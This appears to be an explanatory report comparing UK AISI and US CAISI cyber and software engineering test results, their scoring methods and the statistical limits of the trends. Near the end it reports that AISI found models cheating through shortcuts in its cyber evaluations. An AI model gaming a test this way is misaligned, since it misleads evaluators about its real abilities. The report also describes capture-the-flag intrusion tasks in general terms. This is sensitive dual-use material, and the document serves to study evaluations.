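# Cyber and software engineering results from government AI institutes: how closely the trends match

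## The institutes, their tests and the terms used

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models, chiefly large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both give the models cyber tasks, such as breaking into a test system, and software engineering tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. Scores on both kinds of task have risen steeply since 2023. Neither institute seems to have published a correlation between the two sets of scores, so judging how closely the trends match requires comparing the separate figures.

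UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes cyber skill as dual-use. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or an intruder exploit it. AI companies work hard on coding ability because customers pay for it. If cyber ability follows coding ability, every better programming assistant is also potentially better at attacks, and public coding scores would give governments a rough early warning. If cyber ability improves faster or more slowly than coding ability, only separate cyber tests will show it.

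### The two institutes

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute has tested models since November 2023, and by the time of the Trends Report it had studied more than 30 systems. It shares its findings with ministers, AI companies and national security bodies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) names the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber threats, among the bodies that work closely with AISI.

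CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, according to NIST (2024). MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* called it "recently renamed" on 28 October. The centre published most of its cyber and software results while it was called CAISI.

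AISI and CAISI have different jobs, so they publish different kinds of figures. AISI's Trends Report follows the best available models over several years without naming models or companies, though AISI does name them in its posts on single models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and the state of international competition, so CAISI tends to compare named models at one moment. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. AISI's figures are therefore better suited to measuring growth, and CAISI's to checking whether the same models lead in both fields.

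The American record may also stay short. In November 2026 the news agency AP reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Later that month, however, the centre asked for public comment on a draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. The draft covers methods for measuring how much AI ("SI" in the administration's new wording) adds to what a person could do alone, and does not extend the series of cyber and software scores.

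Several other governments have institutes or partner bodies, but it is unclear whether any of them has published scores for successive models in both cyber and software engineering. The list of posts on UK AISI's website includes a joint exercise in July 2025 on testing AI agents, which covered cybersecurity among other subjects; partnerships with the Canadian and Australian institutes and with France's Inria; a joint statement with Germany; and a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 of an international network on AI measurement. It includes no announcement of such scores from another country. However, the list is not a catalogue of other governments' results, so Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia or the EU could have published scores that do not appear there.

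### How they get the models

Anyone can test a publicly available model, but an institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release or without its trained refusals. AISI tests models through an API, which lets its programs send text to a model and receive replies. Some of the versions it tests are not yet public, and some have different safeguards from the public version. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen task), and it gives this as one reason its scores may understate what a model can do.

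CAISI relies on agreements with companies. It announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The public results therefore cover only part of what the centre has measured.

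Safeguards affect cyber scores more than software engineering scores. A model that refuses to attack a test server fails the task even if it could have completed it, whereas few models refuse to fix a bug. If an institute tested one model with its safeguards on and the next with them off, the cyber score could rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with skill, while the software score barely changed.

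### A cyber task and a software task

Many narrow cyber tasks follow the pattern of "capture the flag", a game that security specialists play for practice. The evaluator sets up a small computer system with a deliberate flaw and hides a short string of characters, the flag, where an ordinary visitor cannot reach it. The system might be a website with a login page. The model receives a brief description of the target and access to a command line. It looks at which services are running, reads any pages or source code it can get, and finds that the site passes text from the login box to its database without checking it. It then enters text that the database treats as a command, gains access and reads the flag. A program compares the string the model submits with the flag.

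Some tests start after a vulnerability has been found. ExploitBench, which the two institutes used in July 2026 to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3, gives the model a known vulnerability and measures whether the model can turn it into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model could be good at that and still poor at finding flaws, so two "cyber" scores may measure different skills.

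The best-known format for software tasks comes from SWE-bench, a public benchmark that AISI uses alongside its own software tasks. Each problem is a real fault from an open-source project. The model gets the project's repository (all of its code) from before the fault was fixed, along with a user's or developer's description of the problem. It has to find and change the responsible lines in what may be thousands of files. The grader then runs the project's tests to check that those that failed because of the fault now pass and those that passed before still do.

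Cyber and software engineering tasks involve much of the same work. The model reads unfamiliar code, guesses what it does, runs something to check the guess, and tries again if the result is unexpected. It also has to keep track of its progress over dozens of steps. This overlap alone is reason to expect the two scores to rise together to some degree.

But each task also requires something that the other does not. In the login example, the model has no bug report showing where the flaw is, and it has to think of inputs that the programmer never intended. Other cyber tasks require breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In the software task, the model must fix the bug without breaking other features, whereas an attack that obtains the flag succeeds even if it damages the website. A repair must also fit what the project's maintainers meant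 the program to do, which may not be clear from the code alone.

### From attempts to scores

Models do not behave identically each time, so one attempt is a poor measure. In the Trends Report AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. The share that succeeded is the model's success rate on that task, and the average of those shares over all the tasks is its success rate on the set. Take an invented set of four tasks:

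| Task | Successes in 10 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 |

The average is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.5, or 50%. A model that solved every task on exactly half its attempts would have the same average, although its results on each task would be different. The average also differs from the chance of succeeding at least once, which may matter more to an intruder who can keep trying. On task 3, with a 0.3 chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of at least one success.

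AISI reports a standard error with its averages, a measure of how far the figure might be off by chance. It divides the standard deviation of the task success rates (their typical distance from the average) by the square root of the number of tasks. In the example, the sample standard deviation is about 0.44, and 0.44 / √4 = 0.22, so the result is 50% give or take 22 percentage points. With 100 tasks and the same spread, the standard error would be about 4 points. More attempts at the same four tasks would reduce it much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set.

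A model's score depends partly on its scaffold and token budget. A scaffold is software that lets the model use tools and act in steps. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and repeats. A token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. In one of AISI's cyber experiments, each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. A better scaffold or a bigger budget can raise the score of an unchanged model, so two series whose scaffolds improved at different times could diverge even if the underlying skills did not.

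AISI draws many of its trends as a best-so-far line, which shows the highest score that any tested model had reached by each date. If four successive models score 20%, 35%, 30% and 50%, the line runs 20%, 35%, 35%, 50%. The line can never fall, so the third model's score does not appear. The highest-scoring model in cyber may also differ from the one in software engineering, and readers cannot tell if the chart does not name the models.

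Changes in percentages are also hard to compare near 0 and 100, where there is little room to move. Odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, avoid this problem. A success rate of 50% means odds of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and 90% means 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A model that goes from 50% to 60% raises its odds by half, from 1 to 1.5. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gains only 5 points but more than doubles its odds, from 9 to 19.

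AISI also grades cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, and it estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability. CAISI has used item response theory to estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks together.

### Three meanings of "track"

To say that cyber results track software results can mean that both put the models in the same order. It can mean that both grow at the same rate. Or it can mean that both jump at the same model releases. These are separate claims, and an invented example shows how easily they come apart. Four models appear at six-month intervals:

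| Model | Cyber success rate | Software success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 50% |
| C | 45% | 55% |
| D | 50% | 60% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and each column rises by 40 points in 18 months. However, the 30-point jump in software scores comes with model B, while the jump of the same size in cyber comes with model C. Someone who watched only the software scores would have expected the cyber jump six months too early.

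An ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, would hide this. The coefficient is about 0.80 for the two columns of scores, which looks like a close match, but −0.5 for the changes from one model to the next (5, 30, 5 in cyber and 30, 5, 5 in software). The first figure is high mostly because both columns go up, as scores for almost any two skills of a quickly improving technology would. Four models are far too few for either coefficient to mean much, but longer series that share an upward trend have the same problem.

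Whether cyber and software grow equally depends on the scale. In odds, cyber rises ninefold, from 0.11 to 1, and software sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. A claim that the two grow at the same rate is therefore incomplete without the units.

Each meaning needs different evidence. Showing a shared order requires named models with scores in both fields. The evidence is strongest for models released at about the same time, because the order cannot then be explained by newer models being better. Showing a shared growth rate requires several years of scores on comparable tasks. Matching jumps are the hardest to establish, because this requires closely spaced releases, small standard errors and reliable dates. AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version. A jump on its charts can therefore appear earlier than it happened.

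## Pre-release tests of single models in 2024

In late 2024, AISI and CAISI twice published cyber and software engineering scores for the same named models, measured at about the same time. Those models are long out of date, but the scores are still relevant to whether the model that leads in one field also leads in the other. Earlier that year, AISI had run both kinds of test on models it did not name.

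### Five anonymous models

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*; its *Fourth progress report* dates the tests to April. AISI tested five publicly available language models, which it labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Each attempted 83 capture-the-flag challenges aimed at high-school students, 12 aimed at university students, and 10 that experts had written privately for AISI. A model had three tries at each challenge, which counted as solved if any try succeeded. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they sometimes worked out what a compiled program did but made no progress on any other type of problem.

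AISI tested only three of the five models on its agent tasks, which it sorted by how long a human software engineer would need to complete them. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that take a person less than an hour, and Green completed less than 10%. Purple and Blue completed none of the long tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. Many of the short tasks were general assistant questions, so the short-task scores don't measure software skill alone.

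In both fields, then, the models could do easy tasks but not hard ones. This is weak evidence of a link, because a model of moderate ability would show the same pattern on any two tests that range from easy to hard.

### What the two joint reports tested

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran separate tests and compared the model with others already on the market. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the institutes had shared results of parallel tests before a model's release. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way.

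AISI's cyber set had 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. Most were at its two lowest difficulty levels, "technical non-expert" (someone with some technical background, such as a software engineer, but little knowledge of security) and "apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional security experience). CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The time the first human team took to solve each challenge ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

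For software engineering, AISI averaged success rates across "task families", groups of similar tasks such as repairing a Linux server, building a small web service or debugging a library. CAISI used MLAgentBench, which tests AI development, only one part of software engineering. The model has to make a machine-learning program more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% matches the best human result.

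In the headline cyber scores, a challenge counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, whereas AISI's software score is the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that scores 90% in cyber and 66% in software is therefore not necessarily better at cyber. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models on the same test.

The table lists the models in order of release and gives their scores in percent, plus or minus one standard error. A dagger marks a figure that was calculated from the institutes' published results and does not appear in them. A dash means the institute did not test the model or showed its score only in a chart.

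| Test | Tasks | Sonnet (old) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov: AISI cyber, non-expert, any of 10 | 29 | 82 ± 7† | 52 ± 9† | – | 90 ± 6† | – |
| Nov: AISI cyber, apprentice, any of 10 | 14 | 29 ± 13† | 0 | – | 36 ± 13† | – |
| Nov: CAISI Cybench, any of 10 | 40 | 35† ± 7.6† | 30† ± 7.3† | 35† ± 7.6† | 32.5 ± 7.5† | – |
| Nov: CAISI Cybench, all attempts | 40 | 25.3 ± 6.4 | 19.0 ± 5.4 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 26.5 ± 6.6 | – |
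| Nov: AISI software engineering | 6 families | 64 ± 9† | 48 ± 12† | – | 66 ± 12† | – |
| Nov: CAISI MLAgentBench | 9 | 46.2 ± 5.3 | 22.5 ± 6.3 | – | 57.3 ± 7.3 | – |
| Dec: AISI cyber, non-expert, any of 10 | 29† | – | – | – | 90 ± 6† | 79 ± 8† |
| Dec: AISI cyber, apprentice, any of 10 | 13 | – | – | – | 46 ± 14† | 36 or 46 ± 14† |
| Dec: CAISI Cybench, any of 10 | 40 | 32.5 ± 7.6 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 45.0 ± 8.0 |
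| Dec: CAISI Cybench, all attempts | 40 | 26.2 ± 6.5 | 21.0 ± 5.8 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 29.8 ± 6.9 | 34.5 ± 7.1 |
| Dec: AISI software engineering | 7 families† | 55† ± 10† | – | 58† ± 15† | 67 ± 12† | 50 ± 12† |
| Dec: CAISI MLAgentBench | 8† | 30.0 ± 7.0 | 23.6 ± 5.3 | 48.7 ± 6.9 | 48.6 ± 6.1 | 47.7 ± 4.0 |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: no clear lead in either field

The upgraded Sonnet scored higher than the best reference model on AISI's cyber tasks and on both institutes' software tasks, but slightly lower on Cybench. None of these differences is large compared with the margins of error. At apprentice level, Sonnet solved 5 of 14 challenges (36%) and the reference model solved 4 (29%). On Cybench, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 (32.5%) and the reference model solved 14 (35%).

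The model's biggest lead over the best reference model was on MLAgentBench, where it scored 57.3% against 46.2%. The institutes' summary gives the reference model's score as 48%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error of the difference is √(7.3² + 5.3²) = 9.0 points. The 11.1-point gap is only 1.2 times that, so chance alone would produce a gap this big roughly one time in five.

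This formula may overstate the error, because both models attempted the same tasks and a hard task lowers both scores. A better method is to calculate the difference in scores on each task, then the average and standard error of those differences. That gives 11 ± 8 points for MLAgentBench and 2.5 ± 9 for AISI's software tasks, so the conclusion stays the same. The institutes had tuned their scaffolds mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which may have given those models an advantage over the OpenAI models in both fields.

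AISI also had people help Sonnet with three cyber tasks that it could not finish alone. In one, Sonnet found every device on a network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. In another, testers gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack. In the third, it found two of the three flaws but could not exploit the one that involved cryptography. Three tasks are weak evidence, but in each one Sonnet failed to turn an idea into something that worked. If that was typical, better coding skills would also have raised its cyber scores.

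### o1: ahead on one cyber test, behind in software

On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, against 35% for the best reference models. By the simple formula, the difference is 10 ± 11 points, which is within the error. The results on individual challenges are stronger evidence for o1. It solved every challenge that any reference model solved, and four that the upgraded Sonnet did not. If the two models were equally good, and each of those four challenges could have gone either way, o1 would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. This suggests that o1 is better than the upgraded Sonnet but is far from proving it.

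o1 did not have the same lead on AISI's cyber tasks. It solved 79% of the non-expert challenges, and the upgraded Sonnet solved 90%. The published apprentice scores for o1 are inconsistent. The report's summary gives both models 46%, but its results section gives o1 36%, as does US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Neither score puts o1 ahead of Sonnet. The 36% may be a copying error, because it is not a possible share of 13 challenges (4 would be 31% and 5 would be 38%) and it matches o1's score for finding vulnerabilities at that level.

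On the software engineering tests, o1 tied with the leading models on MLAgentBench but scored 50% on AISI's tasks, compared with Sonnet's 67%. Although the error ranges of these two averages overlap, o1 scored lower in six of the seven task families, and the average difference across families is −17 ± 6 points. This is the clearest gap in either report between a tested model and the best reference model.

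The gap between o1 and Sonnet may not reflect a difference in programming skill, however. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt their scaffolds to it. o1 fell furthest behind on "Bugged Tools", a task family where the tools a model has to use may be faulty. It scored 24% there, compared with 72% for Sonnet. Without that family, o1 is still behind, but the gap shrinks to 12 ± 5 points.

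CAISI found that o1 beat the best reference model in cyber but not in software engineering, while AISI found that it did so in neither.

### Two cyber tests, two rankings

The upgraded Sonnet scored 90% and 36% at AISI's two difficulty levels, and 32.5% on Cybench. Most of the gap between the institutes' scores is probably due to differences in task difficulty. Both institutes found that the model handled simple attacks and failed at harder ones. In both reports, no model solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes.

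The cyber results differ on whether o1 or Sonnet was better, which may be due to the choice of tasks. Cryptography makes up 15 of the 40 Cybench challenges, including all three that only o1 solved. AISI's set had more tasks on networks and operating systems, where o1 scored slightly below Sonnet. Breaking encryption depends more on mathematics than ordinary programming does, so a model could improve at it with little change in its software scores.

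If two cyber tests can rank the same two models differently, a mismatch between one cyber test and one software test may be due more to the specific tasks than to a difference between the fields.

### Do models that lead in one field lead in the other?

In its o1 report, AISI wrote that it expected ability on one group of cyber tasks, those that involve planning and carrying out an attack in many steps, to correlate with results on long software and AI development tasks. It did not calculate a correlation, and the results would have been a poor test of one because nearly all the scores were close to zero. o1 failed every planning and execution task at apprentice level or above, and it averaged 12 ± 8% on the long software and AI development tasks, which came from only three task families.

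CAISI's December figures allow a rough check because they cover the same five models on both Cybench and MLAgentBench. The correlation between the models' average scores over all attempts is about 0.74. Most of it comes from GPT-4o and the older Sonnet, which did poorly on MLAgentBench and were among the weaker models on Cybench. The other three were practically tied on MLAgentBench but ranged from 26% to 35% on Cybench. With only five models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 15% of the time.

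These results fit the idea that a much weaker model is weaker in both cyber and software engineering. They give little reason to think that a software score can distinguish models of similar ability.

### Why the two reports do not make a trend

Each report compares several models on the same tasks at about the same time, so changes in the tests over the years cannot explain why one model scored higher than another. This makes the design good for profiling a single model, though a scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

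These tests do not show how fast either field was improving. All the models came out between June and December 2024, and the tests changed between the two reports. For MLAgentBench, CAISI raised the number of attempts at each task from five to ten and the limit on messages per attempt from 60 to 100. The December report still describes nine tasks, but its results list eight, and the published averages match those eight.

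Both reports tested both versions of Sonnet. On the eight shared tasks, the upgraded version's average fell from 58% in November to 49% a month later, and the older version's fell from 44% to 30%. The models themselves had not got worse, so the drops of 9 and 14 points came from the new settings, chance or both. They were about as large as the gap between the two versions in November. The Cybench scores changed less, and the upgraded Sonnet's rose from 32.5% to 35%.

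The institutes did not continue this joint format as a regular series. UK AISI's Trends Report covers both fields but does not name the models, and its posts on named models can be narrower, such as its September 2026 post on simulated supply-chain attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026, they published only a cyber assessment. CAISI has continued to publish scores in both fields for named models in its own evaluations.

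## UK cyber success rates by difficulty level

The joint tests of 2024 covered only a few models, all from the same six months. AISI's success rates on narrow cyber tasks go back to models from 2022, apparently the longest public cyber record from either institute. AISI sorts the tasks into four difficulty levels and has usually reported each level separately. Success rates have risen a lot since 2022. However, AISI changed the tasks, the token budget and the number of attempts over that period, and by spring 2026 the best models solved nearly everything below expert level.

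### What the levels mean

UK AISI grades a task by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. The table follows the glossary in its Trends Report. The last column shows how many tasks are at each level in a 70-task set that AISI keeps for comparisons with older models. The counts come from its July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

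| Level | Experience a person would need | AISI's examples | Tasks in the 70-task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little or no security knowledge | Data analyst, engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional security work | Less-skilled hacker for hire, opportunistic criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialism within the field | Ransomware developer, security operations analyst | 19 |
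| Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of several areas | Veteran of the field | 8 |

The Trends Report defines the apprentice level inconsistently, as under one year of experience in its list of milestones and as one to three years in its glossary. The July 2026 post also gives one to three years, so AISI probably uses that definition. The choice of definition affects how impressive an apprentice score sounds, but doesn't change the tasks or the scores.

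The levels rank tasks by difficulty, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. A level also doesn't show how often a person with that experience would succeed. The Trends Report states in the heading of its cyber chart that models perform "as well as technical non-experts", but the chart includes no human success rate for comparison. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at apprentice tasks could be better or worse than a typical apprentice, who would also fail sometimes.

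The experience a task requires is also different from how long it would take an expert, which AISI estimates separately. A task that needs rare knowledge can be quick for someone who has it.

### Growth up to autumn 2025

The chart covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. For each of the four difficulty levels, a line with error bars shows the highest success rate reached by each date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, have different symbols from other models. The chart doesn't name the models, so the apprentice and expert lines could follow different ones.

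Only a few points on the chart come with numbers. The table lists them, using the web version and the UK AISI PDF. Some of the dates come from the PDF's notes on the chart. A dagger marks a calculated figure.

| Model's release date | Level | Success rate | Odds† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | Technical non-expert | passes 20% | 0.25 |
| Late 2023 | Apprentice | under 9% | under 0.10 |
| Early 2024 | Apprentice | just over 10% | 0.11 |
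| Q4 2024 | Apprentice | passes 20% | 0.25 or more |
| Q2 2025 | Expert | first task completed | – |
| Q3 2025 | Apprentice | 50% | 1.00 |

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the late-2023 figure as 9% rather than "under 9%". The practitioner line has no printed values, and the expert line has only the date of the first success.

AISI did not state the size of the errors either, but the number of tasks limits how large they can be. The standard error is largest when a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. It is then √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)), where p is the average success rate and n is the number of tasks. With 25 apprentice tasks, as in the 70-task set, the standard error is at most 10.2 points for a score of 50% and 6.1 points for a score of 10%. The rise of 40 points is therefore at least 3.4 times the combined error of √(10.2² + 6.1²)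 = 11.9 points. Even with 14 apprentice tasks, the number AISI used in November 2024, the rise would be about 2.5 times the combined error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The difference between 9% in late 2023 and 10% in early 2024 is far too small to count as progress.

It is harder to tell whether progress sped up. The apprentice score rose by about 10 points between early 2024 and the last quarter of that year, then by about 30 points over the next three quarters. In percentage points this looks like a sharp acceleration, which the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 would explain. The evidence for acceleration is weaker when measured in odds of success. If the best score in late 2024 was exactly 20%, the odds grew 2.25-fold in the first period and fourfold in the second. But AISI says only that scores passed 20%. If the best score was 25%, the odds grew threefold in each period,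 with no acceleration.

The joint test results are consistent with that. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36% and 46% on apprentice-level tasks, but these scores counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Its average success rate over all attempts must have been lower, and could easily have been 25%.

The first expert-level success, in the second quarter of 2025, was a milestone, but it may have raised the average success rate very little. For example, if the set had eight expert tasks and a model solved only one of them, once in ten attempts, its expert success rate would be 0.1 / 8, or 1.25%.

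### Expert tasks in spring 2026

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* still described leading models as completing expert tasks "occasionally". The next month, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and made available only to a small group. The model succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

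AISI followed this on 30 April with results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a suite that now had 95 tasks. AISI built the harder tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. They include working out what a compiled program does, exploiting errors in how a program handles memory, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* give the same expert success rates for four models:

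| Model | Expert success rate | Successes in 105 attempts† | Largest possible standard error† |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 | 10.1 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 | 10.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 | 11.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 | 11.2 points |

The last two columns depend on the number of expert tasks, which can be worked out from the percentages. AISI gave each model five attempts at a task in its April tests of Mythos Preview. If it did the same here, each score is a whole number of successes divided by five times the number of expert tasks. The full suite had grown to 96 tasks by July and includes the 70-task set, which has 8 expert tasks, so the full suite can have between 8 and 34. Within that range, only 21 expert tasks, or 105 attempts, can produce all four percentages.

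GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is three successes in 105 attempts, or 2.9 percentage points, and the combined error could be as large as 14.5 points. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5's average was higher, but this difference does not show that it is the better attacker.

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 19.0 points and Opus 4.7 by 22.9 points, and Mythos Preview leads them by 16.2 and 20.0 points. These gaps are larger than the combined error of about 15 points, but none reaches twice that error, the usual threshold for treating a difference as established.

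That calculation is conservative because, as in the joint tests, the models attempted the same tasks. If their success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the error in GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 would fall to about 10.7 points, making the lead just over twice the error. Checking this would require each model's score on each task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore probably better at expert tasks than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, but the averages alone do not prove it.

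Mythos Preview's score also fell from 73% to 68.6% between the two sets of results. With five attempts at each of 21 tasks, 73% would be 77 successes, five more than in the later figure, so a single task could account for the whole difference. The reason for the drop is unclear. AISI may have changed or rescored some tasks. It also received a newer version of the model after its first tests, but it said that version was stronger, so that would not explain a lower score.

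The Decoder reported that AISI interpreted the GPT-5.5 result as a sign that cyber ability is growing as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, cyber and software scores should tend to jump with the same models. Two developers reached similar cyber scores within a month, which is consistent with this explanation but also with both companies having trained their models specifically on security work. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires software engineering scores for the same models as well as the expert cyber scores.

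### Why the 2025 and 2026 figures do not form one series

The success rate on expert tasks rose from zero before April 2025 to about 70% a year later, but the tests changed, so these figures don't reliably show how fast models improved.

| | Trends Report (December 2025) | Easier levels (April 2026) | Harder levels (April 2026) | 70-task set (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | All four | Non-expert and apprentice | Practitioner and expert | All four, averaged together |
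| Models | 2022 to October 2025, unnamed | From November 2022, named | From August 2025, named | Named |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 10, then 5 from GPT-5 on | 5 | 5 |
| Token limit per attempt | Not stated | 2.5 million | 50 million | 2.5 million |
| Expert tasks | Not stated | None | 21† | 8 |

The token limit probably matters most. The Trends Report does not state one for its cyber chart, but the 2025 limit was probably 2.5 million tokens, because AISI's April chart of the easier levels used that limit for models of the same period. The limit for the harder levels is now 20 times as high. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. In a 96-task suite, that is about eight tasks. If all eight were expert tasks, they would account for 38 percentage points of a success rate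 based on 21 expert tasks.

The same study found that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A model from 2025 might have scored higher on expert tasks under the 2026 limit, even with no improvement in skill. How much higher is unknown, because the April chart of the harder levels starts with models from August 2025 and leaves out the first model to solve an expert task.

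But the higher limit cannot account for all of the rise. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 appear on the same chart as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview but succeeded on only about half of their attempts. Comparisons within the 2026 chart are much more reliable than comparisons with the 2025 chart.

The set of expert tasks also changed. AISI still defines "expert" as ten or more years of experience, but the 70-task set has 8 expert tasks and the full suite apparently has 21. The 13 extra tasks could be easier or harder for a model than the other 8. The drop from ten attempts to five matters much less.

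The word "advanced" can also cause confusion. Digital Watch described the 71.4% as GPT-5.5's result on expert tasks in AISI's "advanced suite". That suite also includes practitioner tasks, on which GPT-5.5 scored 99%. An average over the whole suite would be between about 84% and 88%, depending on whether it has 19 practitioner tasks (as in the 70-task set) or as many as 32. Someone who compared that average with an expert score from another date would see a false increase.

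The models' ranking may change less than their exact scores when the tasks and token budget change. In July 2026 AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well as two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It made the comparison on the 70-task set with 2.5 million tokens, then on the full 96 tasks with 50 million. The same closed models were the closest match both times. This is encouraging for comparing which models lead in cyber and in software, though it involves only a few models.

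Cheating is another source of doubt. In a July 2026 post, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A grader that checks only the flag would count a shortcut as a success. If newer models find more shortcuts than older ones, and AISI does not remove those successes, some of the growth in scores reflects flaws in the tests.

### When models solve all the tasks

A level is saturated when models solve nearly all of its tasks, leaving scores little room to rise. The Decoder reported that every leading model has fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. "Basic" presumably means the non-expert and apprentice levels. If so, the apprentice rate rose from 50% to about 100% in roughly two quarters, a bigger gain than in the two years before. But in its March post, AISI said only that leading models could complete apprentice tasks "frequently". "Fully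 solved" may therefore mean that a model solved each task at least once, or the models may have had a larger token budget. The practitioner level is also close to saturation, as GPT-5.5's 99% success rate would mean one or two failed attempts in total.

On a best-so-far chart, a saturated level becomes a flat line at the top because the models have run out of tasks, even if they are still improving. If software engineering scores were still rising, that field would seem to pull ahead even if skills in both were growing together. If the software tests saturated first, cyber would seem to pull ahead instead. The apprentice line is therefore most useful for comparing the two fields from early 2024 to autumn 2025, when its scores were well away from both ends of the scale.

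Saturation also makes the usual error bars misleading. If a model solves all 25 apprentice tasks on every attempt, its success rate does not vary between tasks, so the calculated standard error is zero. The model could still fail on other apprentice tasks. If it could not solve 11% of all such tasks, a random set of 25 would include none of those about 5% of the time.

Averages over all levels hide progress on expert tasks. In the 70-task set, 62 tasks are below expert level, so a model that solves all of them and no expert tasks already scores 89%. If a later model raised the expert success rate from 35% to 70%, the overall score would rise by only 4 percentage points. AISI published this kind of average in July 2026, and it would have shown little of the difference that the expert scores showed in April.

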